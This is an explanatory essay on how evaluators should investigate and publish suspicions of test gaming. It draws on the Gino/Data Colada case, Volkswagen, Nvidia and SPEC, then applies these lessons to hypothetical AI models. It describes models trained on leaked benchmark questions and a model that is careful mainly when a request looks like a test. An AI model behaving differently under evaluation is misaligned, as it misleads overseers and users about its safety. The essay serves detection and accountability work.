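Universities have long dealt with accusations that a researcher faked results. Like AI evaluators, the accusers usually see only the published numbers, while the accused holds the records that would show where the numbers came from. Harvard obtained such records in the dispute between Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty, and the blog Data Colada, so the inferences the bloggers made without those records can be checked against them.

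### A private report and four blog posts

Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, the business-school professors who write Data Colada, examined Gino's papers in 2021 with a group of anonymous researchers. They sent Harvard Business School an 18-page report on the four studies where their evidence of fraud was strongest. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), they write that they did so in the fall. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *She Sued the Sleuths Who Found Fraud in Her Data* (2024) puts their first approach in July, a month before the school adopted an interim policy on research misconduct. The school wrote the policy in three weeks without faculty review, and the policy allowed the dean to suspend a professor without pay. Gino argues that Harvard created it for her case.

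Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2024), in *Our (First?) Day In Court*, recount that Harvard investigated for a year and a half and that a three-person committee found Gino guilty of misconduct. In 2023 the dean put her on unpaid leave for two years, and Harvard asked journals to retract three of the papers and to amend the retraction notice for the fourth, which its journal had already retracted because of faked data in a different study. The bloggers published only after this, in four posts beginning on 17 June 2023.

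The Data Colada bloggers stated some claims more firmly than others. They said outright that someone had tampered with the data. They pointed to Gino by elimination, writing that to the best of their knowledge none of her co-authors had carried out or helped with the data collection. They were more careful about how the tampering had happened, and in the third post, for example, they introduced their explanation for 13 out-of-order rows with "We believe". They left the decisive check to Harvard, which had access to original survey files that could prove the suspicion right or wrong. Their claim that "perhaps dozens" of Gino's other papers contained fake data went well beyond the evidence they published.

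### Traces in the spreadsheets

The first post concerns a 2012 study of 101 people, which reported that signing an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom reduced cheating. The rows of the published spreadsheet are sorted almost perfectly by experimental group and then by participant number. The bloggers flagged seven rows that were out of place and two neighbouring rows with the same participant number. Eight of these nine rows were in the two groups that signed the pledge, and the ninth was in the control group, which did not sign. According to the bloggers, no sorting command could produce that order, so someone must have moved rows or changed numbers by hand.

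A hidden part of the Excel file, called calcChain, lists the spreadsheet's formulas in the order Excel calculates them. A row that someone moves keeps its old place in the list, so the list can show where the row used to be. Row 70 was in the group that signed at the bottom, but calcChain placed it between rows 3 and 4, in the control group. Rows 3 and 4 hold participants 3 and 10, and row 70 holds participant 7, whose ID falls between theirs. The bloggers concluded that someone had probably moved participant 7 from one group to the other. They also reported that someone had apparently moved another row within its own group, a move that could not have affected the result.

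The bloggers flagged eight rows in the two signing groups for their position in the spreadsheet, not their values. Those rows showed a very large effect in the direction the study predicted. This would be weak evidence if the bloggers had chosen the rows by their values, because anyone who searches a spreadsheet can find eight rows with an extreme result.

Harvard hired a forensic firm to compare the published data with earlier files. The firm's findings became public when Gino attached Harvard's retraction requests to a lawsuit. In *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) checked their own posts against those findings.

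| Study | What the bloggers flagged | What the earlier files showed |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty pledge (2012) | Nine rows with eight participant numbers, repeated or out of order | All eight numbers were among 11 observations that the firm could not match |
| Cleaning products (2015) | 20 students who gave "Harvard" as their class year | The odd answers were in the original data, but 8 of the 20 rows had altered values |
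| Cheating and creativity (2014) | 13 rows out of order | Harvard's request did not cover this variable, but others had changed |
| Networking (2020) | Ratings that contradicted what participants wrote | Someone appeared to have modified 168 scores |

For the honesty study, eight participants chosen at random would match the bloggers' success at identifying altered rows about once in a billion tries. In the study with the odd class-year answers, those answers were a much poorer guide to which rows someone had altered. The bloggers were still right to suspect that study as a whole, because its main result was highly significant in the published data (p < 0.001) and absent from the original survey data (p > 0.86).

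The bloggers had also avoided a false alarm. Participant numbers 13 and 49 each appeared twice in the honesty study. The two entries for 49 were next to each other and gave the same age, sex and degree subject, so the bloggers flagged them. The entries for 13 were far apart and described different people, so the bloggers attributed the repeated number to a typing mistake. The research assistant's earlier file had two participants numbered 13 but only one numbered 49, which suggests the bloggers were right about both numbers.

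In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino says the bloggers and Harvard are both wrong. She accuses the bloggers of ignoring the control group and two of the study's three outcomes, and of misrepresenting calcChain. But the post did report a second outcome, and the match with the research assistant's file doesn't depend on which outcomes the bloggers chose. Her denial matters more on the question of who changed the data, which row order can't show. For the 2014 study, Harvard also had some evidence of who changed the data, since the file properties listed Gino as the person who created and last saved both versions.

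### The lawsuit

In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard, the dean and the three bloggers for $25 million. Supporters raised more than $378,000 for the bloggers' defence. In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims against all of them. Byrne's *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (2024) reports that Joun treated Gino as a public figure, who has to prove actual malice, and found that she had not plausibly alleged that Harvard knew its statements were false or had reason to doubt them. It also helped that Harvard's retraction requests did not directly accuse Gino of fraud and disclosed Harvard's reasons at length, which Joun noted in his ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor’s Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024).

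The bloggers had argued that their posts presented public data and drew opinions from it, and their lawyer welcomed the ruling as protection for scientific conclusions based on disclosed facts. That defence fitted one sentence in the final post less well. The Harvard Crimson reported that the bloggers wrote they had "received confirmation, from outside of Harvard" that investigators had found modified data. Readers could not check this confirmation as they could the order of the rows, and Gino complained that it implied undisclosed facts.

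The judge allowed Gino's claim that Harvard had broken her employment contract to proceed. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Two months later the judge declined to penalize Gino for suing the bloggers, although he thought the defamation claims were weak (Poets&Quants, 2025). Harvard then filed a counterclaim for defamation, alleging that she had defended herself with a data file last saved in September 2023 and backdated to July 2010. She denies this.

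In November 2026 Judge Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. He found that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). He stressed that the ruling did not determine whether Gino had committed misconduct, and five years after the bloggers' report, no court has decided whether she altered any data. Gino has asked the court to reconsider the contract claim, arguing among other things that Harvard's own rules require clear and convincing evidence (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard's counterclaim is still pending.

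### The US federal rule

A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, sets out how institutions must handle allegations about research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of US health agencies. The government revised it in September 2024, and institutions have had to follow the new version since January 2026. It defines three kinds of misconduct:

- Fabrication is making up data or results.
- Falsification is manipulating the research process, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research.
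- Plagiarism is using other people's ideas or words without credit.

A finding of research misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. The institution must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, but it does not have to prove that the researcher intended to deceive anyone, because recklessness means only indifference to a known risk.

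Recklessness would be a useful category for AI, between carelessness and intent. If Larkspur's managers knew that the training data probably contained the chemistry questions and published Heron's score without checking, they were reckless. The makers of Soofi S, who trusted a misleading label, probably were not.

A case goes through three stages. In the *assessment*, an official decides whether the allegation would count as misconduct if true and whether it is specific and credible enough to lead to evidence. In the *inquiry*, the institution secures the relevant records and decides whether they justify a full investigation. In the *investigation*, the institution examines the records, interviews witnesses and reaches a finding. The rule allows 90 days for the inquiry and 180 for the investigation, with extensions. Until the institution makes a final decision, it may identify the accused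 only to people who need to know, sometimes including journal editors and co-authors.

A suspicious pattern can start a case, but the institution has to examine the records before it reaches a finding. The rule also treats a researcher's refusal to hand over records they claim to have as evidence of misconduct, but an AI company's silence is seldom such evidence.

### A screen that flagged honest trials

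The British anaesthetist John Carlisle showed what statistical screening can find and how often it misleads. When a clinical trial assigns patients to groups at random, the groups' average ages, weights and blood pressures should differ about as much as chance predicts. If the groups are too similar, someone may have invented the data, and if they differ too much, the assignment may not have been random.

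In 2012 Carlisle applied this idea to 168 trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist whose results other researchers had doubted for years, and found patterns that chance could not plausibly explain. A Japanese medical society investigated and concluded that Fujii had fabricated data in 172 papers.

In 2017 Carlisle screened 5,087 trials from eight journals, most of them by researchers nobody had suspected, and flagged about 90 as extremely unlikely. *The New England Journal of Medicine* followed up 11 of its own trials that he had flagged. Ten had innocent explanations. Some authors had labelled a standard error as a standard deviation. With 100 patients in each group, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the mistake makes an ordinary difference between the groups look ten times as large. In other trials, the data did not fit the method's assumptions. For example,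 the method treats measurements such as height and weight as independent, although taller patients tend to be heavier.

The remaining trial was PREDIMED, a Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet with about 7,400 participants. Staff had assigned some whole households, and the patients of some clinics, to the same diet instead of randomizing each person. The researchers retracted the paper in 2018 and published a new analysis with similar results. Carlisle's screen helped the journal correct errors and find a serious flaw. But if Carlisle had publicly alleged fraud in all 11 trials, the follow-up would have supported none of the allegations.

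### Publish at once or refer first?

Referring a suspicion to an institution first lets someone with access to the records find the accuser's mistakes before the accusation becomes public. If Harvard's survey files had matched the published data, the bloggers could have dropped the matter and few people would have known. Referral also gave them a formal finding to cite when they published.

Referral to the university has costs. Readers could go on relying on three of the four papers during the year and a half that Harvard spent investigating. Harvard kept the process confidential even from the bloggers, who could not tell how seriously it was taking their report. A university may also want to protect a famous professor, or to sacrifice one to protect its own reputation. Referral also did not protect the bloggers from being sued.

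Publishing at once warns readers sooner and lets other experts check or add to the evidence. It worked well for Soofi S, whose makers quickly confirmed what outsiders had found in its public training data. But it can bring legal trouble even for a careful critic. Solal Pirelli, a Swiss software engineer, published a blog post in January 2023 about problems in a series of conference proceedings. The chair of most of the conferences sued, and a court convicted Pirelli of defamation in 2025. An appeals court has since overturned the conviction and ordered the plaintiff to pay Pirelli's legal expenses, according to Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs*.

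An accusation can also do damage without being published. F. Edward Dudek, a professor at the University of Utah, told colleagues, lab members and his daughter that his doctoral student Christina Rossi had falsified data. Dudek had access to the data but apparently never looked for evidence in it, and a jury awarded Rossi $160,000.

These few cases can't show which route leads to fewer wrong accusations, but they suggest when each makes sense. An accuser should refer the matter first if someone other than the accused can obtain records that could refute the accusation. There is less reason to wait if the public evidence is enough to establish the claim. An evaluator can also publish a discrepancy that anyone can reproduce while asking for the records that bear on responsibility or intent.

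### What carries over to AI

Evaluators can separate observation from inference, as the bloggers did. "Heron completed 300 of the benchmark's questions word for word" is an observation, and "we believe Larkspur trained on the benchmark" is an inference that readers can weigh. The bloggers also posted their data and code, so Gino could contest particular steps. An AI evaluator can likewise publish prompts, answers and code, but not always the questions, because publishing a private test set ruins it for future use. Giving a second team confidential access to the questions is a partial substitute.

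The bloggers' preference for physical traces over improbable results also makes sense for accusations of evaluation gaming. Unlike a high score, misprints that a model reproduces, transcripts that show it looking up an answer, and code names on a leaderboard all point to something specific that should appear in a company's records. But models provide less evidence of their history than spreadsheets do. CalcChain preserved the old position of a row, whereas a model that recites a question contains no record of who put it in the training data or when.

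Misconduct rules are also designed for judging individuals. In a company, the engineer who knew about the test questions and the manager who approved the announcement may be different people, and perhaps neither knew enough to be guilty of deception.

The largest difference is that AI has no counterpart to Harvard's investigation. Harvard employed Gino and had its own reputation to protect, so it was not a neutral judge, but it was separate from her and could get the original files. If the university group reports Heron's score to Larkspur, it is asking the accused company to investigate itself. A consumer-protection agency can demand a company's records but has no duty to act on an evaluator's complaint.

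The group can still name the records that would prove it right or wrong, as the bloggers did in 2023. These would include the results of any search Larkspur made of its training data.

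## What do disputes over rigged product tests teach?

A manufacturer that knows how others will test its product can build it to do better on the test than in ordinary use. Testers raised this suspicion about Nvidia's graphics software in 2003, Volkswagen's diesel cars in 2014 and Intel's compiler in 2024. They described their findings in different words and had different means of getting an answer from the company.

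### Volkswagen on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organization, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit in everyday driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall that they proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared three cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, with the US limit. The engineers put portable equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator.

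| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | a little over a third of the limit |
| C | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | not tested |

The engineers had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars reported a fault, and none was old enough for its exhaust system to have worn out. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. On a separate trip of nearly 4,000 km, car B averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady speed, so its exhaust system was evidently capable of keeping emissions within the limit.

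The report did not name the makes or allege cheating, and it limited its conclusions to the three cars. These limits were right for the evidence, because a mountain road differs from a laboratory in many ways and nobody had yet looked at the cars' software.

CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then questioned Volkswagen, the maker of cars A and B. According to the EPA's later notice of violation, Volkswagen spent about a year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014, but CARB retested them and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test only after the agencies made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models for sale without an adequate explanation.

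The EPA's notice of 18 September 2015 covered 2.0-litre diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). According to the notice, the software recognized the official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure (quoted in Scientific American, *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*). The regulators could now use much stronger language than the engineers had. One official called the use of such a device "illegal and a threat to public health" (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The university named Volkswagen in its own announcement six days after the notice (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

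For 16 months after its release, the engineers' caution left buyers unable to tell from the report which cars to avoid. The caution still worked because two agencies took up the question and could keep new models off the market. If the university group called Heron "Model A" in its published findings and no regulator followed up, Larkspur would have little reason to respond.

### Nvidia and the word "cheat"

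Futuremark, a Finnish software company, had no such power over Nvidia. It made 3DMark03, a widely used test that scored graphics cards by how fast they drew a series of animated scenes. In May 2003 users noticed that some scenes looked wrong on Nvidia's cards. When they used a special version of the test to move the camera off its usual path, parts of the sky were missing.

Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) traced this to Nvidia's driver, the software that operates the card. The driver detected parts of the test in eight ways. In one scene, it saved work by cutting off the sky just beyond the camera's normal view. This works only if the camera's direction is known in advance, so it could not help a player who looks around freely. The driver also replaced the test's instructions for drawing water in that scene with its own, which produced a similar but not identical picture.

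Futuremark made trivial changes to its test's code, such as swapping two registers (the slots where a processor keeps numbers), and checked that they altered neither the picture nor the amount of work. Nvidia's driver stopped recognizing the test, and the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679. That is a drop of 19.4%, though Futuremark reported it as 24.1%, which is how much higher the old score was than the new one. The score of a card from Nvidia's rival ATI fell by 1.9%, mostly in one scene, and Futuremark suspected that ATI's driver recognized that scene too. ATI soon admitted that it had "optimised" its drivers for the test.

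The audit called Nvidia's methods "driver cheats", and the press repeated the charge in headlines such as GameSpot's *Nvidia accused of cheating in 3DMark 03*. Nvidia had left Futuremark's paid programme for hardware makers months earlier and had accused Futuremark of deliberately biasing the test against its products. On 2 June, ten days after the audit, the two companies issued a joint statement in which Futuremark now called Nvidia's driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat" (reproduced in TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA*, 2003).

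The joint statement withdrew the word "cheat" but none of the measurements. It did not dispute that the driver detected the test, that the score fell when the driver could no longer do so, or that the water looked different. It also repeated that 3DMark03 forbids changes to the workload and said that Futuremark had been obliged to block them. According to the audit, an optimization, unlike a cheat, leaves the picture exactly as the programmer intended. The joint statement did not explain how replacing the water met that definition.

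Futuremark said it now understood Nvidia's strategy differently. It said modern graphics chips differed so much that each might need its own code, which some processor tests already allowed. This is a reasonable argument about how to design the next test, but it doesn't show that Nvidia followed the rules of the existing one. The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) offered a less flattering explanation, that Futuremark couldn't risk antagonizing a company of Nvidia's size and that both sides' lawyers had won concessions. Manufacturers have sued product reviewers over less serious accusations.

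Futuremark could have avoided the retreat by writing something like "Nvidia's driver recognizes our test and does less work, which raises the score from 4,679 to 5,806". All of that was still true on 2 June. By using the word "cheat", Futuremark gave Nvidia something to dispute other than the evidence, and The Register headlined its article on the joint statement "Nvidia didn't cheat".

Futuremark's correction to 3DMark03 did not last. When Tom's Hardware ran the test with a later Nvidia driver, the optimizations that Futuremark had blocked were working again, and the same model of card scored 5,715, up from 4,729. Futuremark had released its altered test to everyone, including Nvidia. Similarly, an AI evaluator who publishes altered questions should expect the next model to have been trained on them.

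### SPEC's rule against tuning to the test

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit whose members include competing computer makers. Its SPEC CPU 2017 suites time a processor on 43 benchmarks based on real applications. The tester must first use a compiler to turn each program's source code into machine instructions, and a better compiler can make the same program run faster on the same processor.

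In early 2024 SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 published results. It said that the Intel compiler used to produce them had relied on advance knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up one benchmark, a program that converts XML documents. SPEC ruled that the method had "narrow applicability" and said it would publish no more results that used it.

Under SPEC's (2020) conditions for publishing a score, a published score is a claim that the methods behind it improve the performance of a class of programs larger than the benchmark suites. SPEC therefore had to decide only what Intel's compiler did and whether it would help other programs, not whether an Intel engineer had meant to mislead anyone. Compiler makers can unintentionally tune their software to a benchmark by using the same programs to check every new version, but under SPEC's rule a result obtained that way is no more acceptable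 than a dishonest one.

The rule also prevented blame from falling on the wrong company. Computer makers such as Dell and HPE had submitted many of the results, using Intel's compiler. A note calling them cheats would probably have been false. An AI developer that builds on another company's model can be in the same position.

SPEC's power comes from its licence, which requires anyone who publishes a score to follow the rules. Any SPEC member can demand the full record of an unreviewed result within ten working days, and SPEC can order a new test. It can't search a company's e-mails, but it doesn't need to, because the rule doesn't depend on intent.

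News reports made the decision sound harsher than it was. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* said SPEC was accusing Intel of tweaking its products for better scores, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* said the optimization "essentially amounts to cheating". But SPEC left the scores in place. A result for an xFusion server that SPEC (2023) published in April of that year still shows 282 points, with the note below it. After a formal finding of non-compliance, which is more severe, SPEC (2024) replaces the scores with "NC" and states the reasons at the top of the page. The company can add an approved explanation of how it fixed the problem, similar to the way government auditors print the reply of the agency they criticize. A company whose result fails review before publication can appeal to a steering committee and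 then to the board.

Intel said it respected the committee's decision. It had less to contest than Nvidia did, because SPEC had accused nobody of dishonesty. SPEC's page of past non-compliant graphics results marks some as self-reported, including two from IBM. A company can more easily report its own mistake if that doesn't mean admitting dishonesty.

The gain was large for a single trick. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that it raised the overall integer score by 9%. That score is the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, so if the whole gain came from one of them, that benchmark must have run about 2.4 times as fast:

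$$1.09^{10} \approx 2.4.$$

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server that used the old compiler with one that had a slightly faster Intel chip and a newer compiler without the optimization. The newer server won on nine of the ten benchmarks but clearly lost on the tenth, the XML program. The servers differed in other ways, but those differences should have affected all ten benchmarks, so the result fits an optimization that specifically helped the XML program.

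However, SPEC added the notes only after Intel had removed the optimization, when customers had already been reading the inflated scores for many months. The notes also give SPEC's conclusion without the technical analysis behind it, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

The successor, which SPEC (2026) released in May, makes the rule more precise. It bans a "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that it would not reasonably help independently written software. A method counts as one if anyone shows that it recognizes the test from a name or file path, that the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or that it relies on information that could only have come from the benchmark. The company can clear itself by showing that the method speeds up at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. If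 both sides succeed, or neither does, the committee considers a list of less definite signs.

This gives the accused company a fair way to win, which most AI benchmarks lack. An AI version could let Larkspur show that the training behind Heron's 84% also raises scores on chemistry tests that other people wrote. Larkspur might try hundreds of tests and report only the one that improved, so the evaluator should choose the tests or require a list of every test the company tried.

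### Changing what should not matter

The evidence against Volkswagen and Nvidia began with comparing results from the usual test and a changed one. The tester changes something that shouldn't affect real performance and checks whether the result gets worse. If it does, and the results for similar products hardly change, the tester looks for code that recognizes the test. SPEC doesn't explain in its notes how it found Intel's optimization, and ServeTheHome kept the test the same and compared compilers instead.

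A worse result on a changed test is stronger evidence of gaming when the change should have little effect on honest performance. Futuremark's change was nearly ideal because swapping two registers leaves the graphics card with exactly the same work. Driving on a road was a much rougher comparison. ICCT said in a press release that diesel vehicles in general emit more on the road than in certification tests, and listed possible reasons including defeat devices, engine settings, broken equipment, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and flaws in the official test. In a later study of European cars, ICCT used expected engine behavior and tests of other vehicles to set emission thresholds above which a defeat device was "likely or almost certainly present". It found suspicious levels in at least 77% of the tests and vehicle averages it examined. Exceeding such a threshold is a good reason to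 inspect a car's software, but the inspection is still necessary.

Comparing the suspect with similar products removes the part of the fall that the change causes for everyone:

$$D = \text{fall for the suspect} - \text{average fall for the others}.$$

For Nvidia's card, $D$ was 19.4 − 1.9 = 17.5 percentage points. But ATI's driver apparently recognized the test too, so subtracting the fall in ATI's score slightly understated Nvidia's advantage. The error could be much larger in AI. If every leading model recognizes a safety test, all of them will behave worse on the altered version, and $D$ will be close to zero even though none of the published scores can be trusted. The evaluator should therefore report the fall in each model's score as well as the difference.

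The table shows how an evaluator could apply the method to a model.

| Change | What a worse result might reveal | Innocent reason to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the answer options or rename the characters in a question | The model remembers the published version | The new version is harder or less clear |
| Rewrite a dangerous test request as an ordinary customer's message | The model is careful mainly when it appears to be under test | The danger is harder to notice |
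| Run the same test from an account with no link to the evaluator | The company treats known testers differently | The account gets another version or other settings |

Editing a test to expose gaming works less well for questions that measure a language model's ability than it did for Nvidia. Nvidia's driver failed to recognize the test after a trivial edit, but Opoku and Banahene found that most of what a language model gains from leaked questions can carry over to paraphrases.

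Safety tests may suit the method better, because the evaluator can keep the dangerous request and change only the signs that it is part of a test. Suppose Heron gives harmful answers to 1% of 500 requests in the standard format, and to 10% when the evaluator rewrites them as ordinary customer messages. If other models get worse by two points on average, $D$ is seven points. The evaluator should ask people who don't know which model is under suspicion whether the danger is equally clear in both versions. It can also add signs of testing to ordinary messages. If Heron then becomes more careful, the signs are probably affecting it. An engineer who suspected Volkswagen's software could have run a similar check by turning the steering wheel during a laboratory test and measuring the emissions.

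### When nobody wrote the code

The strongest evidence about Volkswagen and Nvidia came from the last step, finding software that recognized the test, by the steering wheel in Volkswagen's case and by a scene's drawing instructions in Nvidia's. Someone had to write that software deliberately, so it showed that people at each company had designed the product to behave differently during the test.

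Some AI systems could contain code of this kind. A company doesn't have to run every request through the same model, and Larkspur could write a program that spots benchmark questions and sends them to a more expensive model than customers get. An auditor with access to Larkspur's code could find the program, and its revision history might show who added it and why.

The model itself has no such code to read. It consists of numbers set by training, and it may learn to recognize tests even if nobody intended that. Its training text may include published safety tests and discussions of them. If the company uses artificial examples to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, it may become most careful with requests that look artificial, as test questions often do. The altered test would then show the same gap that a deliberate defeat device would produce.

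Finding no code doesn't clear the company either, because a dishonest developer could produce the same behaviour through training alone. It would only need to reward caution on requests that look like tests and helpfulness on the rest. Evidence of that would be in the training data, the instructions to the people who prepared it, and any internal results that showed the gap before the company published its safety score. Staff interviews could help explain these records. An outside evaluator usually can't demand any of this, whereas CARB and the EPA in effect could by withholding approval.

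The evaluator can still tell Larkspur about the gap. If the company keeps advertising the 1% figure without mentioning the 10%, it can no longer say it didn't know, and the evaluator has a case for holding it responsible regardless of how the model learned to behave that way.

A rule like SPEC's also works when nobody wrote the code. The body that runs a safety test could announce in advance that a score counts only if the rate of harmful answers rises by no more than two points when it removes the signs of testing. It would need to allow for chance, check that the altered requests are equally clear, and let the developer appeal. Heron's score would fail, and the published reason could be that the result "does not hold under ordinary conditions". Some honest developers would lose a score, and a few reporters would call them cheats anyway. But users would get the warning without waiting for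 proof of who, if anyone, intended the difference.

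## What should an evaluator do before and after publication?

SPEC can disqualify a result under rules that companies accept when they publish a score. An outside evaluator who suspects a developer of gaming a test usually has no such agreement, so it should write down a procedure before it knows how the case will turn out. A sensible order is to preserve the evidence, declare interests, settle on a method of analysis, have another team repeat the analysis, notify the developer, assess its response, publish, and correct any mistakes.

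### Save the evidence first

A developer can change or withdraw the model behind a commercial service at any time. Even if the model stays the same, a new run won't reproduce lost answers exactly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, for reasons such as how the provider groups requests.

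Under the network's July 2026 guidance, evaluators should keep every input and output, including those of any AI model that graded the answers. They should also record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code, and label each run as a trial or a final test. An evaluator planning an accusation should also lodge a dated copy of the record with someone outside the team, so that nobody can later accuse the evaluator of editing it. Hamin and Edelman advise reviewing transcripts for cheating by the model. The evaluator should do this before drafting an allegation, because a model that looked up the answers during the test calls for a different allegation from one trained on them.

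### Declare money, jobs and rivals

An evaluator has a reason to keep quiet if it has ties to the accused company, or to accuse if it has ties to a rival. The AI Evaluator Forum addressed such conflicts in AEF-1, a standard and checklist from December 2025 (listed in Transluce's *Governance*). The forum is a network of third-party evaluators founded and chaired by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including a competitor's equity stake and any staff on the evaluation who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

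The employment question doesn't cover people who recently left the company or hope to join it, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR apparently didn't hide the talks, but the checklist answer alone would not have revealed them. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

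Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's stake. This gap matters most for accusations, since a rival gains from a damaging finding. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. None of this is evidence of bias, but a declaration should include all of it.

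Developers' money raises the opposite worry. Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company and has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A useful declaration would therefore cover funding, shares, jobs and job discussions involving the accused company and its rivals over the past four years. It should also include whether the evaluator needs the developer's permission for future tests.

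### Fix the analysis and have another team repeat it

The network recommends preregistration, which means settling the research plan before collecting data. Its version goes further than most, because evaluators also draft and review the report before they get access to the model. This is useful for an accuser, because someone who has already written "If the gap is under three points, we will report no finding" will find it harder to justify reporting a two-point gap as a finding.

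Some of the network's advice needs adjusting for accusations. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests tuning prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final test. This suits an evaluator who wants to get the best performance out of a model, but an accuser needs a precise final result more than a well-tuned prompt. A score of 78% has a standard error of 2.6 points on 250 questions, compared with 1.3 points on the full set of 1,000.

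The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no standard for when a gap justifies an accusation. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing that developers and evaluators may adopt voluntarily. CAISI invited comments on the draft until March 2026. Under the guidance, evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, document the settings they tried and discarded, and report the uncertainty of each result.

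The second team should finish its work before the evaluator contacts the developer. This team needs the plan and the questions, but it shouldn't see the first team's results until it has its own. If the two teams disagree, the evaluator should find out why before making any allegation.

### How other fields warn the accused

Auditors, inquiries, journalists, security researchers and exam bodies all publish findings that can harm someone, and have rules or customs for hearing from that person first.

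| Field | What the accused receives | Usual time to answer | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government audits | A draft report | 7 to 30 days at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Auditors can generally obtain the agency's records |
| British statutory inquiries | The criticism, the supporting facts and the evidence | A reasonable opportunity, with no fixed limit | The inquiry can compel witnesses |
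| Journalism | The allegations, seldom the draft | No fixed limit | Reporters seldom run tests that others can repeat |
| Software security | Full technical details of the flaw | Often 45 or 90 days | The time is for repairing the flaw |
| Exam bodies | The reasons for doubting the score | Set by the exam body | The test taker can often sit the exam again |

The US auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, are the best model for handling the developer's reply. Auditors must obtain the views of responsible officials and include or summarize them in the report. They change the report if the officials are right and explain why if they disagree. If the officials don't answer within a reasonable time, the auditors publish anyway and say that they received no comments.

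The British practice, called Maxwellisation, shows the danger of an open-ended process. It is named after the publisher Robert Maxwell, whom government inspectors declared in 1971 to be unfit to run a public company. Maxwell complained that they had not shown him their criticisms first. The Court of Appeal rejected his case in 1974, but inquiries adopted the practice anyway, and the Inquiry Rules 2006 made warning letters compulsory for statutory inquiries that plan to criticize someone explicitly or significantly.

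John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war held its last public hearings in February 2011 but did not report until July 2016. Critics blamed much of the delay on Maxwellisation, the practice of writing to people a report will criticise so they can reply before publication. Long negotiations over secret documents also delayed the report, and families of dead soldiers threatened to sue unless Chilcot set a deadline. Chilcot defended the letters, saying the replies had led the inquiry to government documents it had never received. The replies therefore made the report more accurate. Evaluators have good reason to ask for replies too, but they need not wait indefinitely for them.

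Journalists' codes are less exact. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to seek a response from people they accuse of wrongdoing, and Britain's broadcasting code says those people should normally get an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond. These codes support giving notice but give little guidance on statistical allegations, which a company can't answer without details of the method.

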